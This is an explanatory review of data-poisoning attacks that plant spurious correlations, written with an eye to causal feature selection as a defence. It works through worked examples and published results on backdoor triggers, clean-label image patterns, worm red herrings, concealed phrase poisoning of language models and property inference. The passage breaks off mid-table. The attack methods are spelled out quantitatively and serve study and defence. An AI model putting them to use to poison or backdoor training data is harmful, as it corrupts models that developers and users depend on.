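# Data poisoning that plants spurious correlations, and whether causal feature selection could defend against it

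## What is a planted spurious correlation?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data. In one common form, an attacker makes a feature of the training examples correlate with a label it has nothing to do with, and the trained model's predictions then depend partly on that feature.

The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Developers collect training data, which consists of examples labelled, for instance, "spam" or "legitimate", and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier so that its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Features are the properties of an input that the classifier can use, such as the words of an email or the pixels of an image. Training favours any feature that helps predict the label, even one that helps only because of a quirk in the data. A spurious correlation is an association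 between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not where the model is used.

### Correlations that arise by accident

Most spurious correlations arise unintentionally. A well-studied case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. To build large datasets for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. The quickest way to write a contradiction is to negate something. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that words like "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong indicators of the label "contradiction".

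Clues of this sort were surprisingly predictive. On SNLI, one of the two datasets in the study, a simple text classifier that never saw the premise labeled 67% of examples correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Full inference models apparently relied on the same clues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues retrained scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, but only 72.7% on the examples that the first classifier mislabeled.

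The association can even be perfect. *Nobody is* and *nobody has* occur only with the label "contradiction" in the data that *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) analyses. Counterexamples to the broader link between negation words and "contradiction" are rare. In a widely used training split of MultiNLI, the other dataset, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts 1,521 entailments with a negation word among 206,175 examples, or 0.7%. A model can get all of those wrong and still have high average accuracy.

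A spurious correlation can exist even when every label is correct. "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict a premise about a boy in a pool. Gururangan and colleagues say that the problem is how the examples are distributed, and that no individual example is incorrect. Checking labels one at a time would therefore find no errors, and an attacker can deliberately exploit this.

### Correlations that someone plants

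*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates accidental spurious correlations from intentional ones and classes data poisoning as intentional. Intentional correlations are not always hostile, since developers sometimes plant one as a watermark to prove later that a model is theirs. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) compare poisoning to the spurious correlations involving negation words. Suppose an attacker puts the meaningless token "mb" into favourable film reviews and labels them negative. A model trained on those reviews can learn to treat "mb" as a sign of a negative review, much as inference models learned to treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction.

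Here "mb" is the planted feature, which the attacker has made appear together with a chosen label. That label, "negative", is the target label, which the attacker wants the model to give when the feature is present. If the attacker also adds the feature to inputs after training to get the target label, the feature is called a trigger. A backdoor attack is poisoning that makes a model behave normally except on inputs that contain the trigger.

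### A spam filter with one planted word

A spam filter's training set might contain 10,000 emails, 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate. A word W occurs in 50 emails of each kind, so W doesn't help the filter tell them apart. An attacker then adds 100 emails that contain W and are labeled "legitimate".

| | Legitimate | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Emails before the attack | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| of which contain W | 50 | 50 |
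| Emails after the attack | 5,100 | 5,000 |
| of which contain W | 150 | 50 |

Of the 200 emails that now contain W, 150 are legitimate. What this does to the predictions depends on the filter, and a naive Bayes filter makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It starts from the odds that any email is legitimate. Then, for each word in the message, it multiplies those odds by the ratio between the word's frequency in legitimate mail and its frequency in spam. ("Naive" refers to the assumption that, within each class, words occur independently of one another.) For W the ratio used to be 1. It is now

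(150 / 5,100) ÷ (50 / 5,000) = 0.0294 ÷ 0.0100 ≈ 2.9.

If the poisoned filter scores a message as 70% likely to be spam, the odds that it is legitimate are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Adding W multiplies those odds by 2.94, to about 1.26, which lowers the probability of spam to about 44%. If the filter blocks messages that score above 50%, this one now gets through.

Adding W alone gets a message past the filter only if the message would otherwise score no more than roughly 75% spam. A blatant spam message at 95% drops only to 87%. But the attacker could put three equally rare words into the same 100 emails. The filter would treat them as three independent pieces of evidence and multiply the odds that a message is legitimate by 2.94 three times, which would lower the 95% message to about 43%. The trick relies on this naive assumption of independence, so it may not work on other kinds of classifier.

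### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the standard vocabulary for describing attackers. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities.

Two of its goals matter for poisoning. An availability attack tries to make the model useless for everybody. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did this to the spam filter SpamBayes by controlling only 1% of the training messages, about the same share as the attacker in the example above. An integrity attack leaves the model working but changes particular predictions in the attacker's favor. Planting W is an integrity attack. The attacker doesn't always need to alter the later input. Nelson and colleagues also mounted focused attacks that kept victims from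 receiving specific emails, where the words that trigger the filter are already in a message someone else will send.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. Gray-box covers everything in between. Planting W requires little knowledge, because the attacker only has to guess that the filter learns from words and choose a rare one. Rarity matters because if W had occurred in 1,000 emails of each kind, the same 100 additions would have raised the odds by only 8%.

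As for capabilities, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, distinguish attacks that change only labels, attacks that change only inputs, and attacks that change both or fabricate whole examples. The spam filter is open to all of these:

- With power over labels alone, an attacker could relabel the 50 spam emails that contain W, after which every email with W in the training set would count as legitimate.
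- With power over inputs alone, the attacker could insert W into 100 legitimate emails that lacked it. The ratio would then be 3.0.
- With power over both, the attacker could write spam that contains W and get it into the data as legitimate mail.

When every altered or added example has a true label, as in the second case, the poisoning is a correct-label attack (usually called "clean-label" in the literature). You can't tell from the table of counts for W which kind of attack took place, because a hundred harmless newsletters that mention W produce the same four numbers as a hundred scams that mention W and are wrongly labelled harmless. The scams would, however, also shift the counts of the other words in them.

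Attackers can influence training labels when those labels come from users. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on Google's work against abuse, reports that advanced spammer groups regularly flagged huge volumes of their own spam as "not spam" to throw off Gmail's filter, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The post doesn't describe those groups planting a particular word, so it is evidence that attackers have a route into the training data, but not that they have used it to plant a spurious correlation.

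### How researchers measure an attack

Researchers report three numbers in nearly every experiment. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker added or altered; for the spam filter it is 100 out of 10,100, or just under 1%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unattacked test inputs. The attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs that the model assigns the target label. Researchers usually count only inputs whose true label is not the target, because a legitimate email classified as legitimate doesn't show that the attack worked.

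*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a planted correlation controlled nearly all predictions on stamped images, with little loss of accuracy on clean ones. Khan and Abusaqer trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 small images of either handwritten digits or items of clothing. In 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images, they stamped a white square, three pixels wide, into the bottom-right corner and changed the label to class 0. In every combination of classifier, dataset and poisoning rate, the classifier assigned between 96.7% and 100% of the stamped test images to class 0. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points on the digits, and the largest drop on either dataset was 3.3 points. For comparison, giving random wrong labels to 20% of the digit images, without the square, lowered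 one classifier's accuracy by 7 points.

This setting somewhat favours the attacker, because even the lowest poisoning rate means 400 doctored images, and the square sits in a corner that is black in almost every picture of a digit. But clean accuracy is a poor warning sign in other settings too, because the planted feature is rare in clean data. In the email example, W occurs in 1% of ordinary mail and half of that mail is spam, so the change in W's weight can lower accuracy by at most about half a percentage point, however much it helps the attacker.

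The success rate can also mislead, because it counts spam that would have slipped past the filter without any poisoning. It is most informative when compared with the result of the same test on an unpoisoned model.

### Poisoning compared with altering inputs after training

In evasion, the other well-known way to fool a classifier, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input to a trained model. Bursztein gives another example from Gmail, in which a spammer noticed that when the same attachment appeared several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last copy. The spammer added an invisible first copy full of reputable domain names, exploiting an association the filter had already learned between those names and legitimate mail.

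A poisoner creates the spurious association. This is harder than exploiting an existing one, because the attacker needs access to the training data and must wait for the next round of training, but the attacker then knows which feature to use, having chosen it. Backdoor attacks combine the two stages, and Vassilev and colleagues note that they are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test inputs. Poisoning does leave evidence in the training set, which a defender can look for before the model is deployed.

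### Cause, effect and confounder

One might object that W has nothing to do with whether an email is spam, and a causal graph makes this objection precise. Each variable in the graph is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B. If someone changed A while holding the other variables fixed, B would tend to change. B is then an effect of A, and changing B directly would not change A. Many words in spam are effects in this sense, because the sender's purpose shapes the wording. For example, a scam email is still a scam if someone deletes the word "prize" from it.

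Two variables can also be correlated when neither causes the other, because a third variable, called a confounder, causes both. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with a classifier that has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. A bird's characteristics determine both its label and where it lives, which in turn determines the background of the photograph. Background and label are therefore correlated, but a duck pasted onto a picture of a forest is still a waterbird.

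The poisoned emails fit the same pattern. A message's origin is a confounder because it affects both whether the message contains W and which label it carries. The association disappears when the data is split by origin. W is evenly divided between the labels in the original 10,000 emails, and neither W nor the label varies among the attacker's 100. A developer can make that split only with a record of where each email came from.

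### A trigger is a spurious feature of the poisoned data

According to two surveys, triggers create spurious correlations in the same sense that accidental clues do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a correlation as spurious when it links the label to an input feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, however strong the link. Under this definition, a trigger is an adversarial feature that the attacker adds to the inputs. Its correlation with the target label is spurious because the correlation comes from a distorted sampling process and is absent from the true distribution.

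Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, put the link in terms of probabilities. They describe data as coming from different environments, and a feature is spurious if the probability of the label given that feature changes from one environment to another. Write Z for the trigger, with Z = 0 when there is none, Y for the label and t for the target label. In the poisoned environment

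P(Y = t | Z ≠ 0) = 1,

because every example with the trigger carries the target label. In the real environment the trigger has no bearing on the label. The two conditional probabilities differ, and so the trigger meets the definition of a spurious feature.

The probability is exactly 1 in Liu and colleagues' attack because its triggers never occur in clean data. If a planted feature is an ordinary word, the correlation is weaker. For W, the probability of "legitimate" is 150/200, or 0.75, in the poisoned data and 0.5 in the original mail. This still satisfies the definition, which requires only the inequality.

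Liu and colleagues infer that methods developed against spurious correlations could be adapted to backdoors, and vice versa, and note that few researchers have tried. This seems reasonable, but a method that works on one problem may not work on the other, even though the two share a definition. An attacker can choose the planted feature to defeat a defence, which crowd workers weren't trying to do when they chose their negation words. The definition also compares two environments, and a developer who has just collected a poisoned dataset may have data from only one of them.

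## How have attackers planted correlations?

In nearly all published attacks that plant correlations, researchers poisoned their own models. Their results depend largely on whether they let the attacker change the training inputs, the labels, the inputs that the finished model receives, or some mixture of these. The most restricted attackers can't get any wrong labels into the training data, but early work on computer worms demonstrated that correct labels offer little protection.

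### Red herrings in computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine by exploiting a software flaw. In the early 2000s researchers built systems to block worms automatically. The systems collect samples of a worm's network traffic, extract the byte strings the samples share, and publish those strings as a signature that filters can use to recognize further copies. One of these systems, Polygraph, was meant for worms that scramble most of their content in every copy. It relies on the strings that have to stay the same for the exploit to work.

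Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, attacked Polygraph by adding strings that the worm does not need, which they call red herrings. Every sample labeled "worm" really is a worm, but the simplest of Polygraph's learning algorithms puts every string that all the samples share into the signature, including some of the red herrings. A later copy of the worm that lacks even one string in the signature evades detection.

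In the randomized version, the attacker picks α unneeded strings and includes each of them in any given copy with probability p. Suppose the system has collected s samples. A particular red herring is in all of them with probability p^s, so on average α·p^s red herrings enter the signature. A new copy matches the signature only if it contains all of those, and the chance of that is p multiplied by itself α·p^s times. The false negative rate, meaning the share of worm copies that the signature misses, is therefore

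F = 1 − p^(α·p^s).

If an attacker uses 400 red herrings and each appears in a given copy with probability p = 0.995, each appears in all s = 100 training samples with probability p^s = 0.995^100, or about 0.606. About 242 red herrings therefore enter the signature. A new copy contains all 242 with probability 0.995^242, or about 0.30, so the signature still misses about 70% of copies after 100 correctly labeled examples.

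The attacker has to balance two effects in choosing p. With a low p, few red herrings occur in every sample, so few enter the signature. With a p very close to 1, most of them enter it, but nearly every later copy contains them as well. To find the best value, take the logarithm of the share of copies that the signature catches, which is α·p^s·ln p. The attacker wants this to be as negative as possible. Its derivative with respect to p is α·p^(s−1)·(s·ln p + 1), which is zero when ln p = −1/s, so the best choice is

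p = e^(−1/s).

The attacker's best value of p is 0.990 if the signature is built from 100 samples, and the signature then misses 77% of copies. For 200 samples the best value is 0.995, and the signature misses 52%. The attacker must fix p in advance, so guessing the number of samples matters a good deal. With p = 0.9, a signature built from 10 samples misses practically every copy, but one built from 100 samples misses only about 0.1%.

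Newsome and colleagues checked the formula with a real exploit for a web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, which left room for 400 two-byte red herrings, and the measured rates matched the predictions. They also describe a more damaging variant, in which every copy contains all the red herrings at first and the attacker drops one red herring whenever a new signature comes out. Every signature is then useless until the system has collected as many samples as there were red herrings. However, the attacker has to find out when a new signature appears.

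To measure the effect in an outbreak, they simulated one with a million vulnerable machines and a thousand monitored addresses. A worm that scans at random infects roughly a thousand machines for each sample the defenders collect. They assumed that, without red herrings, five samples are enough for a correct signature, and by then the worm has infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. That share rises to 33% when the attacker drops 400 red herrings one at a time, and to 30.5% with the randomized version at p = 0.999. They also assumed that each new signature reaches every machine instantly, which favors the defenders.

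How well red herrings work depends heavily on the learning algorithm. Hamsa, a later system, stops adding strings once the signature rarely matches harmless traffic. With the same 400 red herrings and 100 samples, it misses 5% of copies instead of 70%. The attack also fails against Polygraph's naive Bayes learner, a relative of the spam filter in the previous section. That learner sets its alarm threshold from the scores of harmless traffic, and red herrings that never occur in harmless traffic don't change those scores.

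Newsome and colleagues took strings the worm didn't need from harmless traffic. Suppose ten strings tend to occur together in 5% of harmless requests, and each worm copy contains three of the ten, picked at random. Each string then occurs in 30% of worm samples and 5% of harmless requests, so it multiplies a message's suspicion score by 6. A harmless request with all ten strings gets a factor of 6^10, while a worm copy gets only 6^3 times whatever its essential strings contribute. The harmless request scores higher than the worm unless those essential strings occur in fewer than one in 280,000 (about 6^7) harmless requests. The operator then has to choose between blocking legitimate requests and letting the worm through, and collecting more worm samples doesn't help. For spam, Newsome and colleagues suggest filling messages with words from job offer letters, since few people would accept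 a filter that might block a real job offer.

Newsome and colleagues recommend further research on a remedy that is close to causal feature selection. A defender can run the vulnerable software with the worm as input and observe which parts of the input cause the exploit. Red herrings don't affect whether the exploit succeeds, so this analysis excludes them however often they occur. The experiment requires a copy of the vulnerable program, and spam filter developers have no comparable program they could run to find out what makes an email spam.

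### Faint patterns in correctly labeled images

In a correct-label attack on an image classifier, the attacker may add the trigger only to pictures that already match the target label. If that label is "ship", the pictures already contain a ship, so the model can classify them correctly without using the trigger. Earlier attackers got around this by, for example, distorting the pictures until the ship was harder to recognize, or by training a substitute model and searching for the trigger that affected it most. The extra effort is worthwhile because correct-label poison survives inspections that would immediately expose a changed label, as *SAGE* (2026) points out.

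*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives a faint pattern that can be added to any photograph, without using a substitute model or a search. The pattern is chosen to differ as much as possible from the ways photographs ordinarily vary. Neighboring pixels usually have similar brightness. In a simple model of this smoothness, a pattern stands out more when the sum of the squared differences between its neighboring pixels is larger. That sum is largest when every pixel shifts in the opposite direction from the pixels next to it, which produces a checkerboard with one-pixel squares.

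The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Yang and colleagues added the pattern to 20 images of the target class, changing each pixel by at most 10 of its 255 brightness levels. The trained network gave the target label to 95.7% of test images from other classes that carried the pattern, compared with 5.2% for an unpoisoned network. Its accuracy on clean images was 94.6%, compared with 94.1% for the unpoisoned network. With a single poisoned image, the attack's success rate was 74%.

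Yang and colleagues also tested nine earlier correct-label attacks with the same limit of 20 images. Most succeeded less than 1% of the time, and the best reached 35%. This comparison is a little unfair to the older attacks because their designers published results for different settings.

The attack needs more poisoned images when the images are larger. On a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, Yang and colleagues reached a success rate of 84% by poisoning 520 images, which is only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. With 460 poisoned images, the rate was just 59%. The attack was also weaker on two transformers, a newer kind of network than the one in the main test. It reached only 50% and 36% when they were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images. But the attacker can strengthen the pattern at test time, and making it twice as strong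 as in training raised those rates to 89% and 80%.

Attackers can also poison more examples while changing each one less. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which deals with models that predict quantities instead of categories, argues that this is often preferable because it makes the attack harder to notice.

### Words, sentences and grammar as triggers

Planting a correlation is easier for an attacker who can change labels, because the example's true content no longer predicts its label. If a negative film review containing the trigger is labeled "positive", nothing else in the review explains the label, so training pushes the model to rely on the trigger. Most experiments on text change labels in this way.

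The simplest text triggers are rare, meaningless words. Researchers commonly use "cf", "tq", "mn", "bb" and the "mb" of the previous section. Attackers can also insert a fixed sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie", into every poisoned review. Both kinds are easy to spot, because a stray "cf" breaks the grammar of the sentence around it, and anyone who searches for repetition can find a sentence that appears in hundreds of reviews.

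Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used a sentence structure as the trigger. They counted how often each of twenty common structures occurred in the training data and picked the rarest, a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause. They then used a paraphrasing program to rewrite some training sentences in that structure, and gave them the target label. For instance, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". After training, the attacker activates the backdoor by rewriting an input in the same way. Rarity helps because, as with the word W in the spam filter, few clean examples contradict the planted association.

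Qi and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger (inserted words, inserted sentences and grammatical patterns) on classifiers for sentiment, offensive language and news topics. All the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and some reached 100%. Against one defence that filters suspicious text, the grammatical trigger still succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the success rate for inserted words and sentences fell to about 50%.

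Qi and colleagues got these results by poisoning 20% to 30% of the training set, a rate they chose to make the attack as successful as possible while clean accuracy fell by less than 2%. The experiments show that a model can learn a grammatical trigger, but not that it learns one easily. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes grammatical and stylistic triggers as less effective than single words. That may be consistent with Qi and colleagues' success rates, since a model could learn almost any consistent feature at such high poisoning rates, and differences between triggers would appear only at lower rates.

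Some attacks use writing style or grammar as the trigger. According to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), an attack that rewrites text in the style of the Bible or of poetry succeeds more than 90% of the time. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) combines two triggers, an opening subordinate clause and the subjunctive mood. Researchers still usually test defences against these kinds of trigger. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, for example, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) do so on language models with about seven billion parameters and on much smaller ones.

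The choice of trigger affects whether a defence that works by choosing features can remove it. If the features are words, a developer can remove the trigger "mb" from the list. A sentence structure has no entry of its own on that list, but leaves traces in several entries, such as "when" and "if", which ordinary sentences also need. The checkerboard is an even clearer case, because it changes every pixel slightly and no single pixel is the planted feature. A developer could reject the structure or the pattern only if it were itself one of the candidate features.

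### Phrases and groups that occur naturally

An attacker normally has to add the trigger to inputs after training, but this is unnecessary if the trigger is something other people will write anyway. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tried to make a sentiment classifier treat any mention of a chosen phrase as positive. If the phrase were "Apple iPhone", a company using the classifier to analyze tweets would conclude that the public loved the iPhone, even though the people tweeting had nothing to do with the attack.

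"Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models" reports attacks on a sentiment classifier using three phrases: "Empirical Methods in NLP", "this talentless actor" and a film title, "James Bond: No Time to Die". The direct way to attack the film title is to write negative sentences about the film and label them positive. Adding 50 of these to 67,439 training examples made the classifier label all 100 negative test sentences about the film as positive. But a developer who noticed the problem could search the training data for "James Bond" and delete the matching examples.

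Wallace and colleagues therefore built poison examples that never mention the film. They started from the direct examples and replaced words one at a time until no part of the title was left. At each step they estimated how training on the altered example would change the model's predictions about James Bond, and chose replacements that pushed those predictions toward "positive". The results are garbled phrases like "J flows brilliant is great". With 50 such examples, the classifier labeled 49% of the negative test sentences positive, and its accuracy on ordinary validation data fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

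This works because a neural network uses the same parameters for many different words. Training on the garbled sentences shifts those parameters, and the attacker chooses the words so that the shift changes how the network treats "James Bond". A table of counts like the one for W would not reveal the attack, since the phrase occurs exactly as often with each label as it did before. The planted correlation between the phrase and the label appears only in the model's predictions.

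A naive Bayes filter should be immune to the concealed version of the attack, because its weight for a phrase depends on the examples that contain the phrase. Feature selection might also help. If a method dropped "James Bond" because the phrase had no association with sentiment, the network would be unable to respond to it. Wallace and colleagues tested neither approach, and dropping phrases is hardly practical for a model that has to read whole sentences.

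Their attack on text generation was weaker. They fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments plus 150 concealed poison examples, then prompted it with "Apple iPhone". Human readers judged nearly 20% of the continuations negative. Translation was harder still. To make a German-English system render the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee", they relaxed their rule against shared words and let the poison examples have one word in common with the trigger phrase.

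An attack can also target a kind of person or object. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) chose a subgroup of the data and added examples from it with a wrong label. They defined subgroups either by matching recorded attributes, such as education, race and gender, or by clustering examples that a neural network represents similarly. The attacker in these experiments doesn't know the victim's training data or model, but has a separate dataset of the same kind.

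On CIFAR-10, adding 126 poisoned points to a training set of 25,000 images, a poisoning rate of about 0.5%, produced an error of 74% on one subgroup. In a dataset of US adults, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, an attack reduced accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. It used twice as many poisoned examples as there were people in the subgroup. When the number of poisoned examples equaled the size of the attacked subgroup, error outside that subgroup typically rose by no more than 1 to 3 percentage points.

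The headline figures are for the worst-hit subgroups. With a lightly fine-tuned language model on film reviews, even the ten worst-hit subgroups lost less than 4 percentage points of accuracy on average at the highest dose of poison. Models with more freedom to adjust tended to be more vulnerable. At equal doses, the five worst-hit CIFAR-10 subgroups lost 62 points on average with a large network and 33 with a small one. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more rules specific to one subgroup.

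Attacks on subgroups are a problem for causal feature selection because they can use features that affect the outcome. A causal method has reason to exclude the word W, which doesn't make an email spam. But education plausibly affects income, so the method should keep it. If an attacker targets a combination of education, race and gender, the false association lies in how the features combine.

An attacker can also weaken genuine associations. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes poisoning intended to make a classifier unfair by strengthening its reliance on a sensitive attribute and diluting the other features. If the attacker adds many examples in which another feature takes each of its values equally often for every label, that feature gradually becomes uninformative, leaving the classifier with less to use besides the sensitive attribute. A method that selects features from the same data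 could then choose the sensitive attribute and discard features that are genuinely predictive.

### Poisoning to learn about other people's data

Some attackers plant a correlation to learn about other people's training data, and don't care about the predictions it distorts. Suppose several companies train a shared spam filter on their combined emails without revealing the emails to one another, and everyone can use the finished filter. One company wants to know how much of its partners' mail is negative in tone, which might indicate that business is going badly. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) showed how that company could find out.

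The attacker contributes negative emails, all labeled "spam". The fewer negative emails the partners have, the more this shifts the filter, for the same reason that 100 poisoned emails had a large effect on W when W was rare and almost none when it was common. The attacker then infers from the size of the shift how common negative emails were in the partners' data.

Let r be the poisoning rate and t the share of the partners' emails that are negative. Poisoned emails make up a fraction r of the training set, and all of them are negative. The partners' negative emails make up t(1 − r). For a particular negative email x, let q be the probability of "spam" in the partners' data. In the poisoned data the probability becomes

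(r + t(1 − r)·q) / (r + t(1 − r)).

Suppose the poisoning rate is 10% and x is a borderline case with q = 0.4. If 30% of the partners' emails are negative, the probability rises to 0.208/0.37, or 0.56, and a good filter labels x as spam. If 70% are negative, it rises only to 0.352/0.73, or 0.48, and the filter lets x through. The attacker submits x and learns from the label whether 30% or 70% of the partners' emails are negative.

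Real filters don't match these probabilities exactly, so in practice Chase and colleagues queried the filter on 500 to 1,000 borderline inputs. They also trained imitation models on data with each candidate frequency to learn which answers were informative. They tested the attack on US census records and the public Enron email collection. The attacker had to choose between two possible frequencies, for example whether 5% or 10% of the emails were negative, so guessing would be right half the time. With about 10% poison, the attacker was right more than 90% of the time in all the main experiments. Too much poison obscures the data the attacker wants to learn about, and in one experiment accuracy began to fall at a poisoning rate of around 30%.

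Chase and colleagues added a random yes-or-no column to the census data and tested whether attacks could infer its frequency. An earlier attack, which could inspect the network's internal parameters but did not poison the data, did barely better than guessing. Chase and colleagues' attack saw only the predicted labels, but it was almost always right when 5% to 10% of the training data was poisoned. A random column does not help an unpoisoned model predict labels. The poison makes the column correlate with the label, so the model learns to use it and its predictions reveal the column's frequency.

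### Changing only how features occur together

Most of the attacks above change simple totals. For example, adding emails with W makes W more common, and relabeling examples changes the number with each label. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) presents an attack that keeps such totals fixed. It targets generative models, which produce new images that resemble the training data.

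An attacker might start with 1,000 portraits in which having an open mouth and wearing lipstick are unrelated. The attacker could then replace 100 portraits that show only an open mouth with portraits that show both features, and 100 that show only lipstick with portraits that show neither.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open mouth and lipstick | 200 | 300 |
| Open mouth only | 300 | 200 |
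| Lipstick only | 200 | 100 |
| Neither | 300 | 400 |
| Total with open mouth | 500 | 500 |
| Total with lipstick | 400 | 400 |

The correlation between the features rises from 0 to about 0.41, while each feature is as common as before. Checking the features one at a time therefore reveals no change, and checking every pair takes a lot of computation when there are many features. In general, the attacker adds the same amount to each of the "both" and "neither" cells and subtracts that amount from each of the other two. Doing the opposite weakens an association or makes it negative.

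Mohus and colleagues trained two kinds of image generator on photographs of celebrities, with ten clean and ten poisoned models in each setting, and used classifiers to count features in the generated images. The correlation between high cheekbones and being male went from −0.135 to 0.440 in one generator and from −0.063 to 0.161 in the other. The generated images looked the same as those from clean models, and the frequency of each feature did not differ significantly. On photographs of food, the correlation between vanilla extract and baking soda rose from 0 to 0.275, but the correlation between olive oil and eggs hardly changed, from −0.143 to −0.117.

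In the cheekbones experiment, the attacker replaced 58% of the dataset. In a separate test that varied the amount of poison, the effect became statistically significant only once the attacker controlled more than 10% of the data. The attack on continuous features, such as the average amount of red and green in a picture, had mixed results.

Mohus and colleagues suggest that the idea could extend to classifiers, for example by tying a medical diagnosis to one gender, but they did not test this. The arithmetic, at least, still works if one of the two features is the label. In the original spam data, W occurs in 50 emails of each kind. If an attacker deletes W from 40 of the spam emails and inserts it into 40 legitimate ones, the dataset still contains 100 emails with W and 5,000 emails with each label, and every label is still correct. But W now occurs in 90 legitimate emails and 10 spam emails,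 so it multiplies the odds that a message is legitimate by 9, compared with 2.9 when the attacker added 100 emails. The attacker needs to alter only 80 emails, but must be able to edit messages already in the training set, which is much harder than sending new ones.

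## How many poisoned examples does an attack need?

The attacks described so far used anything from one altered image to 58% of a dataset. Much of this variation depends on how rare the planted feature is in ordinary data, as with the word W in the spam filter. If the feature never occurs there, a few poisoned examples may be enough however large the dataset is.

### A guarantee for planted signals

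Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, put this idea into a formula. They were studying collective action, in which users of a platform coordinate changes to their own data. Freelancers might add an inconspicuous mark to their résumés, for example, so that the platform's classifier learns to associate the mark with a sought-after skill. Hardt and colleagues don't regard this as an attack, but the group does the same thing as a poisoner. They call it planting a signal, and their formula has four ingredients:

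- α is the group's share of the training data, which corresponds to the poisoning rate.
- ξ is the signal's density, meaning the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal.
- Δ is the target label's handicap. Among ordinary inputs that contain the signal, it is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and the probability of the target label.
- S is the group's success, meaning the probability that the classifier gives the target label to an ordinary input once someone has added the signal to it.

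Suppose the classifier is optimal, so that it gives every input the label that is most probable for that input in the training data. Then

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · Δ · ξ.

The proof compares the evidence for the target label with the evidence for rival labels at each input x that contains the signal. Let q(x) be the input's share of the group's edited data and p(x) its share of the ordinary data. The group contributes α·q(x) in favor of the target label, and the ordinary data favor any rival label by at most (1 − α)·Δ·p(x). The classifier can fail at x only if (1 − α)·Δ·p(x) is at least α·q(x), so the failure rate at x is at most (1 − α)·Δ·p(x) / (α·q(x)). Averaging over the group's edited inputs weights each ratio by q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the denominator. The average failure rate is therefore at most (1 − α)/α · Δ · ξ, since ξ is the sum of p(x) over all inputs that contain the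 signal.

Real classifiers aren't optimal. Hardt and colleagues originally allowed for this by subtracting a further ε/(1 − ε), where ε measures how far the classifier's choices are from optimal over the data as a whole. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, report that the proof of this part had a fault, which Hardt and colleagues later fixed by changing the definition of ε. The difficulty is that a classifier can ignore a signal found in 0.1% of the data and still be within 0.1% of optimal overall. Under the new definition, the classifier has to be nearly optimal on every input that contains the signal: its choice there must be the best one for label probabilities that differ from the true ones by at most ε. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, use this definition,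 and for a single group their bound becomes

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · ((Δ + 2ε) / (1 − 2ε)) · ξ,

for any ε below 0.5. With ε = 0 it is the same as the first formula.

### A rare signal and a common one

Suppose a group controls 0.1% of a million training examples. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simplified bound for this case, assuming an optimal classifier and the worst possible handicap, Δ = 1.

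| | Very rare signal | Common signal |
|---|---|---|
| Density in ordinary data (ξ) | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary examples with the signal | about 10 | about 9,990 |
| The group's examples with the signal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 − 999·ξ | 0.990 | −8.99 |

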